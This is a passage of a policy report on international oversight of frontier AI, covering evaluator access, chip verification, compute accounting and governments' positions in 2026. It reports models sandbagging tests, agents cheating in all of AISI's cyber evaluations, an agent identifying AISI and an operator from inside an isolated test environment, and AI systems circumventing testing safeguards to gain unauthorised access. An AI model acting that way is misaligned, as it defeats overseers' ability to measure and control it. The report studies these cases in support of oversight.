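| Evaluator | Who grants access | What it can examine | Who may redact | Who publishes | Mandate reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
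| AISI | The developer | Models with filters off, and some internal monitors | No law settles this | AISI | Testing by invitation |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff | Anthropic, but METR may disclose it | METR | Embedded by invitation |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Whatever each agreement covers | OpenAI, which may also request delays | Each assessor | Embedded by invitation |
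| CAISI | Usually the developer | Depends on the agreement | No law settles this | CAISI, sometimes with AISI | Testing by invitation |
| International network | Each member relies on its own access | Models chosen for joint exercises | No common rule | The members | Shared methods only |

None of these evaluators can force a developer to give them access, but the European Commission can, at least in law. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, for an evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out. Other governments could use the article as a template for an international mandate.

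The US government has gone further in practice, without a clear legal standard. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Information reported that in November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The government can therefore stop a release, but outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass. An international body with that power would need published criteria, or other countries would suspect it of favouring particular companies.

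Evaluators depend less on a developer's permission when they test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. AISI found in July 2026 that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A new body could start by testing such models before it negotiated access to others. It would learn much more about risks that were already public than about those still inside a company.

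### Too few evaluators

METR, a small non-profit, works with several of the companies and public bodies involved in testing frontier models. It has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and it investigated the Hugging Face incident. It also advises the European AI Office and works with AISI, which wants it to review the incident in AISI's own tests. No other industry seems to rely so heavily on one non-profit. An error in METR's methods could affect several supposedly separate assessments, and a dispute with one large company could leave a gap in testing that few other organisations could fill.

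AISI had built a technical team of more than 30 researchers by May 2024, so a government can recruit such people if it tries. Most governments will not manage it alone, which is one of the better arguments for a shared international staff. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch when discussing Anthropic's arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

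### Results depend on the test

Irregular, a private security company that evaluates AI models, formed a more mixed picture of GPT-6 Astra than AISI did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes its tests on tasks involving real software and hardware, in which the model succeeded on 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones, 39% of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. Both evaluators found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone who read only AISI's results could think the model was nearly unstoppable, and someone who read only Irregular's could think it still failed most difficult tasks. The model did better on "Hard" than on "Medium" challenges, which suggests that human difficulty labels are a poor guide to how difficult a task will be for an AI system.

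Even a model's name can be too vague to identify what was tested. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later tested a newer version of it. The newer version completed an older range, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts, and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. When a result will inform an international decision, evaluators should report the exact version tested and the number of attempts.

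Computing limits have a similar effect. Evaluators usually cap how much computation an agent may use on a task, and AISI has shown that raising the cap changes the measured capability. A tester with a small budget may therefore report that a model can't do something that a well-funded attacker could get it to do. Scores can also be wrong because agents cheat, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A high score may partly reflect shortcuts, and testers have to read records of what the agent did to find them.

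Common rules could reduce these differences. Two institutes could run the same test on the same model version with the same computing limit, then exchange their records. If their results still differed, they would know the cause was their methods or chance.

### Models that do worse when tested

The hardest problem is sandbagging, in which a model does worse in a test than it could. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not resolve this. A model may recognise a test from clues in an unrealistic task or in the computer it is running on. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that had worked out the institute's name from inside an isolated test environment, despite initial countermeasures. The agent also inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

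That experiment shows that evaluators can't assume a model is unaware of being tested. It does not show that a model would deliberately fail a test, because the agent did not have to hide anything. AISI could not tell how far the agents in its July incident understood that they were dealing with real people, so a test may also provoke behaviour that a model would not show if it knew the consequences were real.

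Access to weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but evaluators should still seek it. With the weights, they can train a copy of the model on the task and see whether its score jumps. With earlier versions, they can look for an ability that seems to vanish shortly before the official test. Evaluators who can only question the finished model can't do either. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and an international body should secure enough access to use several of them on the same model.

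## Technical studies of whether declarations can be checked

Outside evaluators can test only the models that a developer shows them. A rival government would also want to know whether the developer was secretly training another model, and whether the tested model was the one in use. Most verification research tries to answer such questions by monitoring chips, which are much harder to hide than a finished model.

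*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, is the main survey of methods. They assume the violator would be a powerful state willing to spend billions of dollars, and they want verification to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Most of the methods they describe would need years of research first. But they also argue that access can often make up for missing technology; for example, inspectors who can enter a data centre don't need chips that report their own location.

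According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), auditors in any such scheme must confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says and that the company isn't using other chips out of sight.

### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors could begin with a registry:

1. Each country declares its data centres and the AI chips in them. The registry lists every chip's identifier, owner and location.
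2. Inspectors count the chips at a site and check a random sample of identifiers against the registry.
3. Cameras and checks at the exits make sure that no chip leaves without a record.
4. Owners report sales and moves, and inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

New chips are easier to track than older ones because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

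Chips could also report their own location. Several servers would send a chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. That could distinguish Ireland from Singapore, but not two neighbouring buildings. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key so that no other device could reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

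### Inspecting data centres

Besides counting chips, inspectors can check seals, cabling and power supplies, and see whether anyone has modified the equipment. They can't see what the chips are computing, so a rack training a new model may look just like one answering customers' questions.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties to study how earlier inspectorates worked. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one treaty party to check another did. The paper recommends continuous remote monitoring for AI too, with visits when the data look odd. Unusual computing data would trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have often been unwilling to accuse a state with a powerful protector.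 Automatic inspections are a good idea only if false alarms are rare.

Staffing a new monitoring body would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap matters less for counting chips than for judging what training code does, so the body could start with the simpler work while it recruited specialists.

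### From a chip count to a training run

A body can use a chip count to work out the most training that a site could have done:

*training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time*

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Suppose a site has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that training achieves 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site could have produced

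*20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.*

The operator has declared a single training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The declaration could be true, since the site also serves customers, but the body has to find out what the chips were used for the rest of the time. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". It is measured in chip-hours, each being one chip for one hour. The site had 43.2 million chip-hours, and on these assumptions each could yield 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training.

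| Declared use | Chip-hours (millions) | Training FLOP those hours could yield | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 13.9 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | Re-run parts of it |
| Serving customers | 24.0 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Compare logs with network records |
| Switched off or under repair | 3.0 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | Compare with power records |
| Unexplained | 2.3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Ask the operator, then inspect |
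| **Total** | **43.2** | **6.2 × 10²⁵** | Count the chips |

If developers must report runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the unexplained chip-hours are too few for such a run. It would take 6.9 million chip-hours, three times the unexplained amount. Even at full peak speed, the unexplained hours would yield only 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the November 2025 draft treaty, would be much harder to verify. A forbidden run would need 0.7 million chip-hours, so the monitoring body would have to account for more than 98% of the site's time.

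Small gaps could also add up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over four quarters like this one, or across four such sites in a single quarter. The body would therefore have to keep running totals for each company and country. It should also base its calculations on the highest speed at which a chip can train a model, since chips work faster when they use less precise numbers.

Companies could adopt similar accounts before any treaty exists. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job on their chips and publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. The totals are meant to show whether a company has cut the share of its computing used for research that makes AI more capable, for instance from 66% to 20%. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons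 to mislead. That is accurate enough to detect such a cut, but at the site above a 6% error would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too large to enforce a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Chip features that record use

Engineers could put a small secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could count the chip's operations, compare the contents of its memory with the declared work, or control which other chips it exchanges data with. A regulator could also issue licences that expire, so that a chip stops working unless its owner follows the rules.

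This would give a much more detailed record than a visit, but only for chips that have the feature. Both sides would also have to trust that nobody had built a hidden weakness into the processor or its enclosure. China would have good reason to worry about hardware supplied by an American company, and the United States would worry about Chinese hardware.

### Monitoring power and networks

An outside sensor avoids some of this problem because the operator doesn't control it. During training, chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect this cycle. From five minutes of simulated readings, their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator was hiding nothing, with a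 false-alarm rate of 1%.

At that rate a site would still produce about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. Combining a full day of readings caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective concealment the researchers tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding a run also needed 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. But other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the meter, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre.

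A sensor on each chip can be more exact. Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors record a chip's power use during approved work and later look for anything different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this on one Nvidia H200 chip running a very small model. The monitor was trained only on permitted work, yet it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

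These results are impressive for one chip, but if 20,000 chips had such sensors and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, inspectors would get more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on a reference recording that covers every type of permitted work and no forbidden work. When Kimpson left out a type of permitted work, the monitor raised almost constant alarms. Inspectors would notice that error, but when the reference included forbidden work, the monitor could miss training without any sign that something was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

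Network traffic can also provide evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a monitor on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The monitor would convert all traffic into hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data, and record the time of each. Changing the data changes its hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash. The body would keep the hashes while the operator kept the data. If the body later asked about a particular period, the operator would have to produce data that matched the hashes from that period and show that the declared work explained the traffic. A job that ran entirely inside the data centre would leave little trace on the link, so the body would also need the chip-hour accounts.

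### Re-running parts of a declared run

To check what a training run actually did, a body can have parts of it repeated:

1. During training, the company saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data for each stage. It gives the body hashes of these records.
2. Afterwards, the body picks some stages at random.
3. The company loads the records for those stages into a data centre that both sides trust. The hashes reveal whether anyone has changed the records.
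4. The data centre repeats the stages and tells the body only whether the results match.

Suppose a run has 10,000 stages and the company has lied about 100 of them. If the body re-runs 300 at random, it has a 95% chance of picking at least one false one, using about 3% of the original computation. Re-running can't reveal a run that the company never declared. The trusted data centre could also check other claims, such as the company's reported test results. Evaluators could use the hashes to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company released.

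A mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft from June 2026, points out that a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software could also cause one. Governments would need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, because the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every one as a violation and wouldn't deter anyone if they accepted every excuse.

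Cankaya proposes a system that combines network monitoring with re-running and that operators could add to existing data centres. Each side would make its own simple devices for the most sensitive steps and compare the results, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. The design aims for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has yet built the full system.

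### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal things that sensors can't measure, such as whether managers told staff to keep an experiment out of the records. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help check a wide range of claims. They estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the knowledge to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing, so a monitoring body could realistically keep track of where many of them worked.

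Informants have to know about a violation and be willing to talk, which is dangerous if their employer is an authoritarian government. They can also be wrong or dishonest. Their evidence is most useful when it gives inspectors something to check, such as the address of an undeclared building.

### Hidden sites and smaller runs

The most serious objection is that a cheat would use an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by their large cooling systems. In the one analysis they rely on, a classifier found every facility above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If the operator actively hides a site,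 they think even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go unnoticed.

At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, and 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in the same time, so satellites alone cannot enforce either threshold. The best answer is for inspectors to track chips instead of searching for buildings, since a secret data centre has to get its chips from somewhere. This works well for new chips, but chips already in circulation will remain a weakness for years. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

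Developers could also spread a run over several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that clusters of around 5,000 chips could train a large model together, so a body might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that a body could detect such a run by knowing which machines at each provider were training. The paper tests a way to identify those machines using readings from their chips. This method still requires access to each provider's machines, and somebody has to combine the results across companies and borders.

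A simpler option is to limit how much data chips can exchange. Inspectors could require groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. The groups could run models that answer text questions, but they couldn't efficiently train a large model together. One group alone would take more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and over six years to reach 10²⁵. Inspectors could check the limits with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. However, the slow connections could also prevent legitimate uses such as generating video.

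### Can companies keep their secrets?

Re-running exposes the most valuable information, because the trusted data centre needs the code, the data and the model. Other methods can leak more than they seem to. For example, the study of chip readings cites earlier research in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Inspectors visiting data centres could follow confidentiality rules like those for chemical plants, but these wouldn't prevent leaks from badly designed equipment.

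One way to check a declaration is to let software examine the data and report only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. They relied on confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data hidden during a computation. The technique also protects the tester, who may not want to reveal questions about biological weapons or let a developer prepare for the test.

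Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers didn't build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China. For state secrets, both sides could oversee a neutral data centre. This plan is reasonable, but governments would still have to agree on where to put the data centre and who could repair the machines.

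### What could start now

The table lists the main secrets at risk and the likely time to first use. The estimates in years come from Scher and Thiergart, who call them rough.

| Method | Secrets it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts | How much computing a company has, and where | Less than a year |
| Inspections and cameras | Layout, equipment and site security | Visits now; joint monitoring of exits in less than two years |
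| Location from signal timing | Approximate location | Two to four years |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Possibly the model, if it reads the memory | Less than two years to design and test one version, then time to make and fit it |
| Power monitoring | Activity levels, and perhaps the model's structure | Simulations and a test on one chip |
| Network records | Little, if only hashes leave the site | Pilots |
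| Re-running | Code, data and the model | Pilots; needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the person knows | Now, with legal protection |

The pilots are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's work on a re-running system with network monitors and one rack of H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Publishing failures matters because the companies developing these systems have an interest in making them sound ready.

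Researchers still disagree about how soon a treaty could rely on such tools. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would be verifiable even if governments needed them very soon. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, gives a less optimistic overview in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026). David expects that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

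These views conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different amounts of computing will stay in use. Inspectors could already confirm that a data centre is switched off, but they can't yet confirm, to the standard rival powers would want, that one in use is doing only permitted work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, also found that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing with governments and industry.

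Researchers also disagree about what to build first. Some would start by verifying that chips are only running approved models, which could support a complete pause on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into this approach. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue under agreed limits. A monitoring body that receives declarations of training runs needs this harder kind of verification, because detecting that training is happening doesn't show whether it is the declared run.

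## What governments and companies have endorsed and refused

A monitoring body depends on what governments and AI companies will accept, because inspectors can count chips only where a government lets them in. Their public positions are the best evidence of what they will accept, but most of these positions commit them to little. A prime minister can sign a call for a new institution without promising to fund it or admit its inspectors. A public refusal is slightly better evidence, because it annoys allies and is awkward to reverse.

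### The American refusal

At a Security Council debate in September 2025, the United States rejected efforts to assert "centralized control in global governance of AI", according to the United Nations' summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) identifies the speaker as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, but quotes the phrase as "centralized control and global governance of AI". The UN's wording leaves room for a body that collects incident reports without controlling anything, while Klare's version rules out any global governance.

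In keeping with the broader refusal, a White House official announced on 1 September 2026 that the United States would ask the G20, a group of large economies, to create no new institutions for governing AI. That would exclude even a small secretariat that only filed reports. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that the G20 can't compel anyone, but that national governments cite its agreed language when they act at home. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

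Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), a commentator's newsletter, reports that the G20 meeting approved American-backed guidelines for "flexible" governance and that China accepted them. The newsletter is thin evidence, but if its report is right, China accepted much lighter language at the G20 than it supports at the UN.

Three weeks later President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Kratsios repeated the refusal at the Security Council the next day.

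The United States does cooperate on AI when it chooses the partners and the subject. It agreed to an incident channel with China that same week. In June it had hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. There, it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists ten new members of Pax Silica, including Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the European Union. Three months later, leaders of all four signed a call for an international AI institution. They evidently don't want to choose between Pax Silica and such an institution, but Washington could make them choose.

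### What China supports

China has been more welcoming in principle. At the 2025 debate, its executive vice-minister for foreign affairs, Ma Zhaoxu, urged countries to reach a consensus on global AI governance. A year later, China was still not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China can comfortably support oversight there because it has a veto on the Security Council and many friendly governments in the General Assembly.

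Supporting a UN role also does not commit a government to admitting inspectors. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes. If that is right, China might join a body that receives declarations and incident reports but would refuse to let it evaluate models with full access to their workings. Nobody has tested this with a serious offer, and China might accept evaluations that take place in neutral data centres or reveal only a result.

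China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries later that year. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and that its tentative headquarters is in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so it is not a monitoring body, and nobody has proposed that it inspect Chinese developers. It could still compete with a monitoring body for members, because it offers poorer countries technology and training, while a monitoring body would mainly offer them information about risk.

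The same month, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. This may be a more useful opening than the new organisation, because testers who agree on a method can compare results without entering one another's laboratories.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Companies, academics and civil society groups also took part. The UN's scientific panel presented its first report, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of AI governance. The United States sent an adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

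In the UN consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first. A universal body would therefore be under pressure to spend much of its budget on access to AI. That isn't a reason to exclude countries that want this help, since a government without trained staff can't investigate an incident or understand a test report. But the founders would need to reserve money for monitoring.

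Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion that officials and experts held privately after the meeting. Several thought Geneva had given governments in the global South their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly extends that mandate, the most inclusive forum on AI will close without having negotiated anything.

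### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The clearest endorsement of a new institution came on 21 September 2026. The statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published that day, begins with AI systems that have circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It then makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
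- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

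The requests cover reporting and testing, and verification is a more ambitious task than the UN's advisory body was willing to recommend in 2024. However, the signatories only ask others to "explore" an institution, and they don't offer to host it, pay for it or accept its findings. It is also unclear who would make testing mandatory, since companies could remove the rule if they wrote it into their own protocols.

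Press reports differ on how many countries signed. The list of 21 September has leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, plus the President of the European Commission. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, also counted 20 countries that evening, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 the next day. The difference is probably due to Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed, giving the original list 21 national signatories from 20 countries, though a new country may have joined overnight.

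France, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, which shows that support for oversight is not limited to rich Western countries. But none of them is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or their main Chinese competitors.

In November the European Union objected to the UN committee's modest resolution on AI governance, even though its Commission president had signed the Call. A government can want an institution and still dislike a particular text, but designers of a monitoring body shouldn't assume that every signature on the Call will lead to a vote for their proposal.

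### The Security Council, Paris and Bridgetown

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate that week, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September France used its Security Council presidency to hold a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. It argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. That argument could matter later, since the Council can bind every UN member, but it has little effect for now because the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

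France then gathered a smaller group. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as of 9 November:

| Type | Signatories |
|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs |
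| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI |

France was the only one of the six states not on the Call's list in September. Fewer states signed in Paris, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed specific commitments on testing. Policymakers, researchers and developers agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to set up a public repository. They also accepted oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation by third parties.

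A standard format would help even if companies published nothing new, because results now come in forms that are hard to compare. The promise's value depends on who decides what is sensitive, since a company might withhold the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment.

The signatories agreed on the urgent need for tangible, immediate results in incident reporting, transparency and risk management. Laws in California and the EU already offer models for turning that aim into a legal duty.

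Two weeks later, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework with credible and independent oversight. He wanted more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Existing laws hardly cover near misses, so this was one of the more useful requests any leader made in 2026. He also wanted the framework to include the whole world, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

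Governments could agree on an incident form, a list of national contacts and a small secretariat within a year. A treaty with inspections would take far longer, judging by the chemical weapons treaty, under which inspectors made their first visits at least six years after negotiations began. Guterres's successor will have to decide whether to press for the deadline.

The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, focuses on investment in AI capacity in the global South. Participants suggested regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The pools could also help with monitoring, since a country could use its share to test the models it imports.

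### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. At the UN in September, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to act as an "honest broker" and draw up one set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. This may be why Britain was not on the Call's list, since it would gain little as a mediator by taking a side before the talks begin.

Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

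- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told the committee that the experts might be embedded in AI laboratories, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which was due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December.

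The announcement does not mention a new institution, which is the part Washington has refused most firmly, and Burnham told the committee that he had borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump. This approach is sensible if the aim is to get the United States to agree to something. But without an institution, somebody else would have to collect the reports and send the evaluators, and "quick to report" is no use until governments decide whether it means one day or fifteen. A bill before the British Parliament would set a deadline for a related duty by requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

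Britain plans to seek this international agreement before it passes an AI law of its own, despite pressure from members of Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting to legislate weakens its case, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain could require at least that one leading developer to report incidents before asking the rest of the G20 to do the same. A short law on reporting alone would run little risk of scaring off investment or conflicting with whatever the G20 agrees, which are the objections the government would probably raise.

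The timetable is also tight. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, promised that full details of the G20 priorities would follow only after Miami, in a written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes a plan that has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, and mentions internal disagreements.

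Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, also from Chatham House, that Britain can use the presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. Their support would matter most for the guardrail on independent experts, which would require access to American and Chinese laboratories. Britain could make progress on incident reporting with fewer countries, since governments can start by sharing information about incidents on their own territory.

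### What the companies have asked for

Some AI companies have asked for more oversight than the American government will accept. At the Security Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies should not build AI systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This would put the burden of proof on developers, but it would have little effect until someone else judges the evidence. According to Xinhua, he also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another about new vulnerabilities.

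In its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI calls for a stronger American testing centre. Anthropic has gone further by proposing a global AI body, and Hallas notes that the governments' Call echoes this proposal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Council for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier AI. He also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

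A ban of that kind is a good place to start, because no government would publicly defend the opposite position. But the existing convention on biological weapons shows how little a ban achieves without inspectors. The new ban would help a monitoring body only if it also required testing models for the banned ability and reporting the results.

Self-interest could explain Amodei's call for a slowdown, which several rivals backed. A company near the front of the field loses little from a pause that binds everyone and may gain from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The call may also be sincere. Burnham said some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails.

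How companies act when oversight is inconvenient is better evidence. Just before that remark, the MP Liam Byrne had reminded Burnham of Anthropic's recent redactions. Anthropic had also let METR into its offices and allowed it to disclose that there were redactions, which is more than most developers have done. This suggests that Anthropic will accept evaluators but will set the terms itself.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI were not on the Paris list on 9 November. Their absence alone doesn't show opposition, since the list was still open and the French hosts chose whom to bring together. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has a clear commercial reason to dislike a body that tracks or limits chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the G20 meeting in September at which the United States argued against new institutions, but attendance is a poor guide to a company's position. Altman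 also attended, and three weeks later he asked the Security Council for common standards.

### Should companies have a seat?

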